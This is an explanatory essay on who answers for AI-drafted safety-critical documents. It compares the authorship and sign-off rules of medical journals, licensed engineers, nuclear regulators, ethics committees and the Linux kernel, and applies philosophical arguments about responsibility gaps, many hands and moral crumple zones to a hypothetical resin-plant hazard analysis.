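# Assigning responsibility when AI contributes to safety-critical analysis

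## What AI now drafts, and what it means to answer for a document

Safety-critical analysis is the written work people rely on to decide whether something is safe enough to do, such as opening a chemical plant, releasing a new AI model, or enrolling patients in a drug trial. Errors in it can lead to harm. Language models, the AI systems that generate text, now write parts of these documents, and a person usually still signs them. Whether that person answers for the contents depends on what the signing involved and on what it means to "answer for" a document.

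### Three kinds of document

A risk assessment sets out what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. In a warehouse where forklift trucks cross the route that staff walk to the canteen, for example, the assessor lists the crossing as a hazard, judges that a collision is fairly likely and could kill someone, and proposes a barrier and a separate gate. Much of the skill lies in noticing hazards, because nobody will propose a barrier for one that isn't listed.

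A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, and sketches one for an AI model on general release. Its objective is to keep the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence consists of test results and reports from outside experts who attacked the model. The scope covers the model only until it has improved by more than a stated margin, after which the developer must write a new case. The reader should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases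 after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s cast doubt on the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Critics object that a good safety case is very hard to write and review, and that a poor one gives false comfort. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

In an ethics review, a committee examines whether proposed research treats its participants acceptably. For example, if researchers plan to interview people who have left violent partners and to confirm appointments by text message, a committee member might ask who else reads the participants' phones. The paperwork consists of the researchers' application, the consent form and the committee's written decision.

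The usual division of labour looks like this, with many local variations.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who approves it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A manager, safety adviser or consultant | A colleague or safety professional; sometimes nobody | A manager, for the employer | Workers, contractors and visitors |
| Safety case | The company that builds or runs the system | An independent assessor or a regulator's staff | The company's board, a regulator, or both | Operators, users and people living nearby |
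| Ethics review | Researchers write the application; the committee writes the decision | Committee members and their office | The committee | Participants, the research institution and funders |

The drafter is whoever produced the text or analysis, whether a person, a firm or an AI system. The signatory approves the document in their own name. The duty holder is the organisation or person with the legal duty to keep the activity safe, often an employer or a plant operator. In a small workshop the owner may be all three. Large projects divide the work among many more people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) for a proposed nuclear plant in Texas records the company's application, a review by the regulator's staff and a separate review by an advisory committee, all before the commissioners decide.

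### How much of the drafting AI does

By late 2026 AI drafting is common in workplace safety, though surveys disagree about how common. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), built a database of 247 industrial uses of AI, partly from a survey it ran in late 2024. Its researchers' paper, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), already described language models as widely used to support risk assessment. The most direct recent figure comes from TRADESAFE, a US seller of safety equipment, which polled 514 workers in September 2026. Of the 399 who could see how their employer produces safety documents, 51% said that generative AI helps to write them, according to Human Resources Director's *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (2026). Surveys of AI use in safety work generally, not only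 in drafting, vary widely. In Safety+Health's *NSC and Wolters Kluwer Enablon explore use of AI in safety*, about 20% of nearly 1,100 safety leaders reported extensive use and another 62% moderate or limited use, while HSM's *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts* (2026) put active use among British safety professionals at one in ten. The samples differ too much to average, and firms with products or courses to sell ran some of the polls. The US Department of Energy (2026) reported that an AI tool produced 208 pages of nuclear licensing material in a day, compared with four to six weeks for a team. Its nuclear office intends to have AI write first drafts and experts refine and review them, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026).

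### Four meanings of "responsible"

In the warehouse example, suppose an AI system drafts the risk assessment and leaves out the forklift crossing. A manager signs it, and a month later a forklift hits someone on the way to lunch. The question of who was responsible has several answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this with a story about a drunken sea captain, and *Hart on Responsibility* lists the senses he drew from it: role, cause, liability and capacity. Writers on AI have since adapted his list, and four senses matter for documents.

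One sense of being responsible for an accident is **having caused it**. The omission in the draft contributed to the accident, as did the manager's failure to spot it and perhaps the driver's speed. A cause need not be a person, so an AI system can be responsible in this sense, as a storm can. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats causation as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability. An inquiry can therefore sensibly start with causes, but finding them doesn't settle who is morally responsible or legally liable.

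**Holding a role.** *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* separates tasks from duties. The manager had the task of assessing the site, and the employer had the duty to keep it safe. An AI system can have a task, but it cannot bear a duty because it is neither a legal person nor, on that paper's account, a moral agent. An employer that uses AI for the drafting therefore keeps all of its duties.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, count someone as answerable for something if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it. This is weaker than blame, which depends on their reply. The manager may have a good one, for example that the canteen moved after the assessment. Safety engineers try to maintain a "just culture", in which people report mistakes without fear. Ryan and colleagues chose this sense of answerable because they found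 the usual philosophical talk of praise and blame too condemnatory for such a culture.

**Being liable.** A liable party is open to a legal penalty or to paying damages, whether or not it can explain what happened. The warehouse company might have to compensate the injured worker even if nobody there can say why the crossing was missing. Ryan and colleagues point out that lawyers use a safety case after an accident to trace where the risk arose. They also note that where liability depends on fault, evidence of diligent work can protect the person who did it.

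In practice, a person can answer for a document in one of these senses but not another, and most of the trouble arises when this happens with the last two. Ryan and colleagues describe a "liability sink", a person who takes the blame for an AI output that they did not create and may not understand well enough to correct. Their example is a clinician who uses a software recommendation in a treatment decision. A manager who signs an AI-drafted risk assessment can end up in a similar position.

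The public seems to assign blame based more on whether someone checked a document than on who drafted it. TRADESAFE showed respondents a faulty safety procedure and randomly varied how it had been produced. If AI had drafted the procedure, nobody had checked it and someone was badly hurt, 56% put the blame on the company's leaders or its safety department. The figure was 49% when a person had written the procedure, and 39% when AI had drafted it and someone had then reviewed it. Review reduced the blame on the organisation, and it would be useful to know how much of that blame shifted to the reviewer.

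### Accountability as a relationship

To be answerable, a person needs someone to answer to. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the standard account of this relationship in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), writing about European Union officials. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum is any person or body in a position to demand the account, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional tribunal or a superior.

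The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes some things that are often called accountability, such as transparency. Bovens counts openness as a precondition, because a forum needs information, but publishing something does not oblige anyone to defend it. In a report on using AI to prepare safety analyses for transporting small reactors, for example, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026) acknowledges that its authors used Microsoft Copilot. Readers learn that a tool played some part, but nobody has to justify anything as a result.

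Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of a sanction. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from volunteering information. He requires only that consequences be possible, and he prefers the word "consequences" because they can be informal, come from a body other than the forum, or even be rewards. A damaged reputation or a veto counts. This reduces the conflict with just culture, because an engineer who answers to a board that can reject the work is accountable in Bovens's sense even if no one has threatened to punish honest mistakes.

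Responsibility is harder to assign in organisations. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to what an organisation does that an outsider struggles to find out who did what. A forum can hold to account the whole organisation, whoever is at the top, any member it picks, or each individual according to their contribution. He thinks the last is the fairest, and gives the example of medical disciplinary tribunals, which try to establish whether the individual physician's work met professional standards. AI drafting makes this approach difficult because, if a language model made the largest contribution, the largest share of responsibility goes to something that cannot appear before a tribunal.

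### Four conditions for answering for a document

For a safety-critical document, Bovens's definition can be turned into four conditions. A person answers for the document if:

1. **They are identifiable.** Someone outside the organisation, or an injured worker inside it, can find out who stands behind the document.
2. **They can explain its basis.** They know where the figures came from, why it lists these hazards and omits others, and which parts an AI system produced.
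3. **They had the power and the time to change or refuse it.** They could have sent it back, and had long enough with it to discover whether they should.
4. **They face a forum that can impose consequences.** Somebody entitled to ask can question them, and something may follow from the answer.

Three of these come more or less directly from Bovens. The third is not on his list, but it rests on his requirement that actors account for their own conduct, since a document's contents reflect little of what a person did if that person could not have changed it. Even a powerless signatory could perhaps have protested or refused to sign, but a forum that asked about this would be examining the decision to sign and would learn nothing about why the document omits the crossing.

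This working test does not state any country's law or settle who deserves blame, and a document can pass it and still be wrong. The second and third conditions are matters of degree, since nobody can explain every line of a thousand-page safety case. Even so, the test helps identify weaknesses quickly. Only 18% of TRADESAFE's respondents said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety content. Independent review of AI-drafted documents was reported by 74% of company leaders but only 23% of safety professionals. TRADESAFE's vice president suggests that leaders may believe there is a check that workers do not see. A less charitable reading is that the safety professionals are right, since many of them would do the reviews themselves.

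A named approver may be unable to answer for a document, as an invented case shows. A chemicals distributor hires Dana Holt for six weeks to cover for its safety manager. At four one afternoon, an AI system finishes a 60-page risk assessment for a new solvent tank, which a tanker is due to fill at six the next morning. The form needs a name in the approval box, and Holt types hers. This meets the first condition, because anyone can see who approved the assessment. But Holt has never worked with solvents and cannot explain why the assessment treats the existing ventilation as adequate. She has no authority to delay the delivery, and one evening is too short to check the calculations. She will have left by the time anyone finds an error, and she has no professional licence. The company logs faults in AI-drafted documents as software tickets, so nobody with power over her will ask her about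 them. If the tank leaks, a court may well fine the distributor, but nobody will be able to account for the ventilation figure.

### Why medicine is a useful comparison

Medicine has had signatories like Holt for decades, without any AI. Drug companies have paid writing firms to draft journal articles about their products and then recruited academic physicians to appear as the authors. The terms "ghost author" and "guest author" come from that practice. A ghost author contributed substantially to a paper but is not named on it. A guest or honorary author is named without having done enough to qualify. Some writers use "guest" for a prominent name added to impress readers and "honorary" for a courtesy to a head of department. One paper can have both a ghost who knows how the analysis was done and a guest who does not. An AI draft with a hurried signature has the same structure, and it can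 cause the same kind of harm, since doctors prescribe based on what they read about a drug's safety.

Medical publishing is also useful to study because there is so much evidence about it. Lawsuits made companies' internal correspondence public, researchers surveyed authors about who had done what, and journal editors wrote rules, including the authorship criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Few other fields have both rules on naming and disclosure that have been in use for so long and records of what people did under them.

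Some differences between ghostwriting and AI drafting make responsibility harder to assign, and others may make it easier. A ghostwriter may object to a misleading sentence and can later testify about who asked for it. A language model cannot testify, but a company that keeps its prompts and drafts may have a fuller record than a ghostwriter could remember. Drug companies often hid the ghostwriter because readers would have discounted an article they knew the manufacturer had drafted, whereas an employer that uses AI for a risk assessment is mostly trying to save time. A rule that failed to prevent deliberate concealment might work better against haste, or it might fail again because a hurried signatory knows even less about what is in the document.

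## What the rules on authorship and sign-off require

Medical journals, licensed engineers, nuclear operators, research ethics committees and the programmers who maintain Linux have rules about who puts their name to a piece of work and what that commits them to. Most of these rules are older than language models. Some fields have adapted them to AI, each in its own way, and others have not yet done so. All of the rules hold a person or an organisation responsible. They differ on how much that person must have done and on whether anyone needs to know that AI helped.

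### Authorship in medical journals

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) is a small group of editors whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. They contributed substantially to designing the work, or to gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
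2. They drafted the work or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for all of it, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The second ICMJE criterion can be met either by drafting the work or by reviewing it critically. A physician who helped to plan a trial can therefore meet it by reading a finished manuscript and commenting on it seriously, without writing any of it. This means a professional writer or a language model can produce the whole text without anyone breaking the rule. ICMJE does not define "critically", so it is hard to say how thorough a reading must be to count as a review.

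Under ICMJE's criteria, writing assistance or technical editing alone does not make someone an author. ICMJE wants people who did this work acknowledged by name, with a description of what they did. A company's medical writer can therefore be legitimate if the article acknowledges them. If the writer also analysed the data, the other authors should give them the chance to review and approve the manuscript, so that they can qualify for authorship. ICMJE warns against using the criteria to exclude such people.

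The fourth criterion is a promise that an author can make without being able to explain the work, since they can keep it by finding a colleague who can. ICMJE does expect authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part, and to have confidence in their co-authors' integrity. It also encourages journals to publish contributor statements, which list what each person did. These help with Bovens's problem of many hands, because an outsider with a question about the statistics can see whom to ask. ICMJE concedes that these statements don't settle how much work, and of what quality, makes someone an author.

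ICMJE bars chatbots from the byline because, it reasons, they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The rule applies whether the chatbot corrected the commas or analysed the data and wrote the paper. A human who did that analysis and writing but went unnamed would be a ghost author. For a chatbot, ICMJE instead relies on disclosure and makes the human authors responsible for everything the chatbot produced.

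In January 2026 the ICMJE expanded its guidance on AI into a new Section V. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* covers reviewers and editors as well as authors, and all of them should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. Reviewers and editors should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that cannot guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have agreed. Under the older guidance, authors should disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements and AI used for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Neither text requires authors to report what share of the draft came from AI or how they checked that text, so "We used a chatbot to help with drafting" could describe one paragraph or the entire paper.

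The same update, listed in ICMJE (2026), added a section on authors' access to data. The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* says the section concerns data from clinical trials. Access matters for answerability because an author who has never seen the data can approve a manuscript but cannot say where its figures came from. This is an old problem in company-sponsored trials, and the committee revised its advice on sponsor agreements and academic freedom at the same time.

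The authors decide who qualifies for authorship. ICMJE says journal editors are not responsible for deciding who deserves authorship or settling disputes about it; if the authors cannot agree, their institution should investigate. This is understandable, since an editor has no way of knowing who did what, but it means that the people who judge whether a guest author qualifies are often the ones who invited the guest. Outsiders have somewhat more recourse after publication, when the corresponding author should remain available to answer criticism and requests for data.

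### The engineer's seal

Professional engineers licensed by US states mark finished plans and reports with a personal seal, which they may use only on work done under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership body, defines this as being actively engaged in the engineering from conception to completion, and either making the decisions or supervising the people who do. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not enough, whereas the ICMJE rules let an author join the writing late.

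The details vary by state. In North Carolina, according to ethics training material from the state's Department of Transportation (NCDOT), the engineer must have authority to change or reject the work both during it and at the end, must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions, and must keep the calculations and other records. The engineer also bears the burden of proving all this. Two engineers can seal the same document if each notes under the seal which subject matter they certify. Dana Holt, the temporary safety manager who approved a solvent assessment that she could not explain or delay, would fail almost every part of this rule even if she had a licence.

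NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion by the society's ethics board, applies responsible charge to AI drafting. In the case it considers, an experienced environmental engineer used an unfamiliar AI tool to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for modifying groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client thought the report read as if two people had written it but found it otherwise satisfactory. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

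The board found that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but criticised the engineer for putting the client's private data into the tool without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It also found that the engineer had not maintained responsible charge of the plans and that sealing them was unethical. The board considered using AI to draft plans acceptable in itself, but thought AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

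The verdict on the report does not obviously fit the definition. AI wrote the first draft and the engineer reviewed it afterwards, which the definition seems to exclude. Perhaps the verdict fits because the engineer was involved before the draft existed, having observed the site for over a year, gathered the information and refined the prompts. The board compares using AI responsibly to directing an intern. An engineer directing an intern sets guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenges the intern's work, and accepts it only after understanding it. But the engineer in this case supplied the information for the plans too. The main difference between the two documents seems to be how well they were checked. If so, engineers can rely more on later review than the definition suggests.

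An engineer who joined only to refine an AI's draft would struggle to claim responsible charge. This will matter if more organisations follow the US Department of Energy's plan to leave first drafts to AI. The department's tool produces citations, and Nuclear News reports that it worked from earlier safety analyses written by human experts. Citations help a reviewer explain where a statement came from, but are less help in explaining why the analysis leaves something out.

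The board is inconsistent on disclosure. It reasons in its discussion that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents, which warranted disclosure under the code's section on giving credit. But it concludes that the engineer had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about using AI, unless the contract required it, just as with other design software. It recommends that engineers consider disclosing AI use when it plays a significant role.

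### The operator's safety case

A safety-case regime places the duty on the organisation that runs the plant, whereas bylines and seals belong to individuals. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches standard conditions to nuclear site licences, and condition 14 requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. ONR's *LC 14*, a guide for its inspectors reissued in January 2026, explains what "adequate" tends to mean. Licensees often use contractors to write or review safety cases. They must then set criteria for choosing the contractors, assess their competence before, during and after the job, and show that they understand what they are buying well enough to judge it.

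Several people share responsibility for a safety case. ONR expects the licensee to specify which qualified people produce each document, who owns the finished case and who is in charge of the process. Managers at an appropriate level must approve the documents before the activity starts. For work with the most serious potential consequences, people independent of both the authors and the operators may also have to assess the case, after which a nuclear safety committee considers it.

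The amount of scrutiny depends on how much harm could result if the work were badly conceived or carried out, not on how likely the authors think that harm is. This is a sensible precaution with any author, and particularly with AI, because a draft that wrongly describes a danger as remote will not get a lighter review as a result.

ONR also suggests that inspectors check whether people in key roles can raise issues and have time to review the documents and discuss them with those affected. Neither ICMJE's criteria nor NSPE's definition mentions time. ONR's suggestion is only guidance, and an inspector may look at something else instead, but it comes closest to addressing the problem of a reviewer who has one evening to check a long assessment.

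The guide contains nothing specific to AI drafting. By the reasoning that applies to contractors, a licensee would own an AI-drafted case as fully as any other. The usual checks on a contractor are hard to apply to a language model, though. A company can ask a consultant about their training and previous projects, and question them when something looks odd. To assess a model's competence, the company would presumably have to test it on plants whose hazards are already known, and repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model.

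More specific guidance may follow. In September 2025 the magazine New Civil Engineer reported that the regulator was looking at AI-enhanced drafting as part of a review of its safety assessment principles, according to a campaign group's summary of the article, CND Salisbury's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025). A strategy paper from the Nuclear Institute, a British professional body, calls for guidance on using generative AI in technical documentation and safety-case support. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers a different subject, AI that operates inside nuclear installations, and is not a formal regulatory position. It does restate the general principle that the duty holder must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, and it mentions trials of language models in the regulator's own work. If a company and its regulator both relied on similar models, they might overlook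 the same hazard.

### Votes in ethics committees

An ethics committee decides as a group. In the United States, federal regulations known as the Common Rule govern most publicly funded research on people. A study that goes to the full committee needs approval from a majority of the members present. The committee can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a rejection. For some lower-risk studies, a single experienced member can approve the application, but only the full committee can reject it.

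The committee must keep a list of its members and minutes of its meetings. The minutes must give the number of votes for and against, but need not show how each member voted. They must also give the reasons for requiring changes to a study or rejecting it, but there is no general requirement to give reasons for a simple approval. This poorly serves someone harmed in an approved study, who would most want to know why the committee thought the risk acceptable. The committee and its institution are responsible for the decision, and it may be hard to get an explanation from any one person.

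The Common Rule regulates the committee's decision but does not specify who drafts a reviewer's notes or the committee's letter. The minutes record a member's vote the same way whether the member read the application or an AI summary of it. Institutions can add their own policies, and they could easily adapt ICMJE's rule on confidential manuscripts, since research applications often contain unpublished plans that the applicants have not agreed to share with an AI company.

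### The Linux sign-off

Thousands of programmers contribute to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by sending proposed changes to maintainers. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The certificate covers only where the code came from, so a programmer can truthfully sign off on code that does not work.

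The Linux kernel project has an unusually explicit rule about AI, although it covers code rather than safety analysis. Its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the origin of the code. The human must review all the AI-generated code, ensure that it complies with the licence, sign off in their own name and take full responsibility, which goes well beyond certifying the code's origin.

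For part of 2026, the Linux kernel documentation also asked contributors to label AI help with a separate "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model version. In July a developer proposed replacing the model's name with "LLM", arguing that the names gave AI companies free advertising and conveyed little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated the change for comment and noted that at least one maintainer was already deleting the labels. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that developers proposed abolishing the label in October, partly because only about 10% of recent changes carried it. By November the published rule no longer included the requirement.

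In the argument over the label, Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, said that clear expectations about AI are necessary even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied sharply that developers should understand what they submit and that their choice of tools is irrelevant. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that when terrible defects turn up, nobody will readily know whether AI-generated code introduced them. That makes it harder to learn from the defects, but it matters less for deciding who must answer for them, because the same person signed off either way.

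Maintainers still want to know how a change was made, but they want this in the cover letter, not in the permanent change log, according to a news report that LPAR quotes. Another idea from July, suggested by the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev, was a label listing what the AI did, such as design, code or tests. Such a label would be more informative in a safety document than the name of a model.

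The rule also requires checking, at least for bugs found with AI. The AI assistant must try to reproduce the bug, build and verify a fix, and state explicitly anything it could not build or test. The project added this last requirement because maintainers were wasting time on unverified reports. A plant manager reading a hazard analysis would probably learn more from a list of unchecked calculations than from a notice that AI had helped.

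Linux kernel maintainers now also use AI to review incoming changes. Posch (2026) reports in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that they run several models on each change to weed out invented findings. AI may therefore have helped both write and review a contribution before a human maintainer decides whether to accept it.

### One hazard analysis under five rules

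Suppose a company makes resin in a heated reactor that needs constant cooling. An AI system drafts most of an 80-page hazard analysis from the plant's drawings and operating instructions. An engineer then edits it for two hours, or 90 seconds a page, correcting some valve numbers and rewriting the summary. She sees nothing wrong with the section on loss of cooling, which relies on a backup pump. But that pump runs off the same electricity supply as the main one, so a power cut would stop both.

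If this were a medical paper, two hours of editing would not make her an author. She would need to have contributed substantially to the design or the analysis, for example by choosing the method and judging the results, and to have critically reviewed and approved the draft. If no one else had done those things either, the paper would have no eligible author, because the AI system cannot be one. Since the AI did analysis as well as writing, the paper would have to disclose which tool the company used and what for in both the methods section and the acknowledgements. She and her colleagues would decide whether she qualified, and they might interpret the criteria generously.

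A licensed engineer would identify herself through her seal, but she should not seal this analysis. She could seal it only if she had decided at the outset which parts of the plant and which failures to examine, and had tested the conclusions as the work developed. An engineer who had done that would have had a good chance of asking what powers the pumps. She would not have to disclose the use of AI unless her contract required it. However, many states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer from licensing, in which case the analysis may not need a seal.

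Britain regulates major chemical sites separately from nuclear ones, but the nuclear model is easy to apply. The company would own the analysis, and the engineer would be one of several contributors. Her two hours might be acceptable if other qualified staff had done the underlying work and an independent assessor had reviewed the cooling system. A loss of cooling could kill people, so the analysis should get the more demanding review even if the draft makes the accident sound unlikely. A manager would approve it before the reactor started. The company would have no specific duty to disclose its use of AI, but a competent inspector who asked how it had produced the analysis ought to find out.

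An ethics committee would not normally see a document like this. If one had to approve it, the engineer would be the applicant, and the members would be collectively responsible for the decision without needing to have drafted anything. They could refuse to vote until they had seen an electrical drawing, if someone thought to ask for one. They would learn about the AI only if their forms or policies required applicants to mention it.

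The Linux rule requires the engineer to sign in her own name, review everything the AI wrote, and take full responsibility for the cooling section as well as the rest. The rule sets no minimum review time, so spending two hours does not in itself break it. She would describe the AI's part in a covering note. If she also followed the practice for bug reports, she would list what she could not verify. An honest list would be long, because she reviewed the work at 90 seconds a page.

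The table compares the rules, as written, with the four conditions for answering for a document.

| Rule | Identifiable | Able to explain the basis | Power and time to change or refuse | Forum with possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical authorship | Yes, on the byline | Partly: authors promise to get questions resolved | Power through final approval; time not mentioned | Partly: institutions investigate disputes, but the criteria set no penalty |
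| Engineer's seal | Yes, by the seal | Yes: in North Carolina the engineer must be able to answer questions | Power throughout the work; time not mentioned | Yes, under state licensing law |
| Nuclear safety case | Yes: the licensee, with defined roles inside it | Yes, but spread over several qualified people | Managers can withhold approval; inspectors may ask about time | Yes, the nuclear regulator |
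| Ethics committee | The committee, but not always how each member voted | Partly: reasons required for changes and rejections, not for every approval | The full committee can refuse; no minimum time for review | Yes, federal regulators, mainly for the committee and institution |
| Linux sign-off | Yes, by the sign-off line | Implied by the duty to review all AI-generated code | The contributor can decline to submit; time not mentioned | Partly: maintainers can reject the work, but the AI rule sets no penalty |

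## Arguments about whether someone can answer for a text they did not write

Medical journals let an author join the writing late, but an engineer who joins late may not seal the work. These rules reflect different views of what it takes to answer for a document. Philosophers have debated the question since long before language models, though mostly in relation to machines and government departments. The resin plant is a good test of whether their arguments apply to paperwork. Suppose the engineer signs the AI-drafted hazard analysis without noticing that the two cooling pumps share an electricity supply. A power cut then stops both pumps, and the reactor explodes.

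### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can cause harm for which it would be unfair to blame anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can fully predict or control what it does.
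3. Therefore, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for some of the harm it causes.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. An ordinary lift comes with a manual describing what it will do. The operator is responsible for the consequences if the lift behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. But the manufacturer of the adaptive lift could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

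Nobody can predict exactly what a language model will write either, but the engineer does not need to, because she can read the result. The lift acted before anyone could inspect its decision, whereas a hazard analysis has no effect until someone relies on it. She could have traced the backup pump to its power supply on the drawings, and she had much more control over whether to sign the draft than over what it said.

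Matthias considered and rejected this kind of solution. Another of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. In a footnote, he raises the "trivial solution" of having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He objects that the system was meant for places with no expert, and that nobody would need it if an expert had to come with each machine. This objection is less persuasive for documents, because an AI drafter is useful alongside an expert as long as checking a draft takes less time than writing one. If proper checking takes just as long, a company can save time only by checking badly, and Matthias's responsibility gap reappears for economic reasons.

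### Many hands

The problem of many hands, which Bovens applied to accountability, comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson defends personal responsibility against the conclusion that nobody is to blame because nobody's share was large enough.

In a later essay, Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, sets two tests. A person is responsible for an outcome to the extent that their act or omission was a cause of it, and that they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He then shows that many familiar excuses fail these tests. The resin engineer might try three of them:

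- **"If I hadn't signed it, a colleague would have."** If this excuses her, it would also have excused the colleague, and so on until nobody is responsible.
- **"I didn't know about the power supply."** Ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence. She need not have foreseen this particular mistake, only that mistakes of this kind were likely.
- **"I had no choice."** People who say this usually had choices but disliked them. She could perhaps have refused to sign, asked for another week, or listed the sections she had not checked.

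The reply about ignorance also weakens Matthias's argument. Nobody could have predicted that the model would omit the power supply, but anyone who signs AI-drafted analyses should know that such drafts can leave things out.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Many people contributed to the explosion, including whoever chose the pumps, but only a few approved the cooling section without checking what powered the pumps. He concedes that this approach has limits, because an organisation can do more harm than its members are individually to blame for.

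Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible for the organisation's design. They would look for weaknesses in its procedures and correct them or recommend changes, and if they failed to do so, everyone would know whom to blame. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which is difficult because the best-informed people often depend on their colleagues for information. At the resin company, an overseer might decide how much review time an AI-drafted analysis gets. Thompson acknowledges that this would add yet another person to the process, but that person would have a clearly defined job.

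### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who work with automated systems can take blame that belongs elsewhere, which protects the system's reputation at the expense of the nearest human. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to leaving out the people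 who designed the control room and the managers who had put up with clogged filters for weeks.

A language model can describe a pump it has no data on as fluently as one it has full data on, so the prose gives an engineer little indication of where the analysis is weak. Polishing a text with AI can also hide problems. The academic Koki Kato, who uses AI to improve his English, reports in *An author's approval has a history* (2026) that it sometimes weakens his argument while improving the writing.

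But the operators had to interpret alarms during an emergency, whereas someone reviewing a document can usually take longer if their employer lets them. An employer can therefore more easily avoid turning a signatory into a crumple zone, and has less excuse for doing so. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate her concept, so they show that blame can shift this way but not how often it does.

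### The senior-author analogy

The opposing case starts from ordinary academic practice. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Authorship Without Writing*, imagine two professors. Smith asks Charlie, a junior researcher, to draft a paper from her idea, criticises the draft, checks the revision and adds her name as senior author. Jones does exactly the same, except that her "Charlie" is a language model. The argument is short:

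1. Smith counts as an author of her paper.
2. Whatever makes Smith an author would make Jones one too.
3. So Jones counts as an author of hers.

Smith meets all of ICMJE's criteria without writing any of the text, and Jones contributes the same things. Anyone who denies that Jones is an author must either find a relevant difference between the two or deny authorship to many senior researchers who now have it. Hurshman and colleagues would accept counting both as authors or neither. Their claim is about what counts as authorship, and they allow that there may be good reasons to discourage people from writing as Jones does.

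The argument covers only people who do what Jones does:

- She gives the model the basic idea for the thesis, a rough structure for the argument and some representative citations.
- She carefully evaluates the draft and suggests improvements, which the model makes.
- She reviews the result to confirm the quality of the argument, the accuracy of the citations and the paper's contribution to the field.
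- She adds her name, which makes her accountable for the content.
- She discloses both her own role and the model's.

Hurshman and colleagues tentatively add a stricter condition, that Jones may have to vouch for every part of the paper. Smith can leave Charlie to answer for some of the work, but Jones cannot do the same with a model, because a model cannot answer for anything.

Some safety signatories could meet these conditions. The table compares two people: an engineer who plans an analysis and has two weeks to check it, and a manager who receives a finished draft the evening before a deadline.

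| Condition | Engineer with two weeks | Manager with one evening |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the idea, structure and key sources | Yes, by choosing the method and which failures to examine | No |
| Evaluate the draft and request changes | Yes | Barely |
| Confirm the argument and the citations | Yes, against drawings and calculations | A few spot checks |
| Accept accountability | Yes | Yes, by signing |
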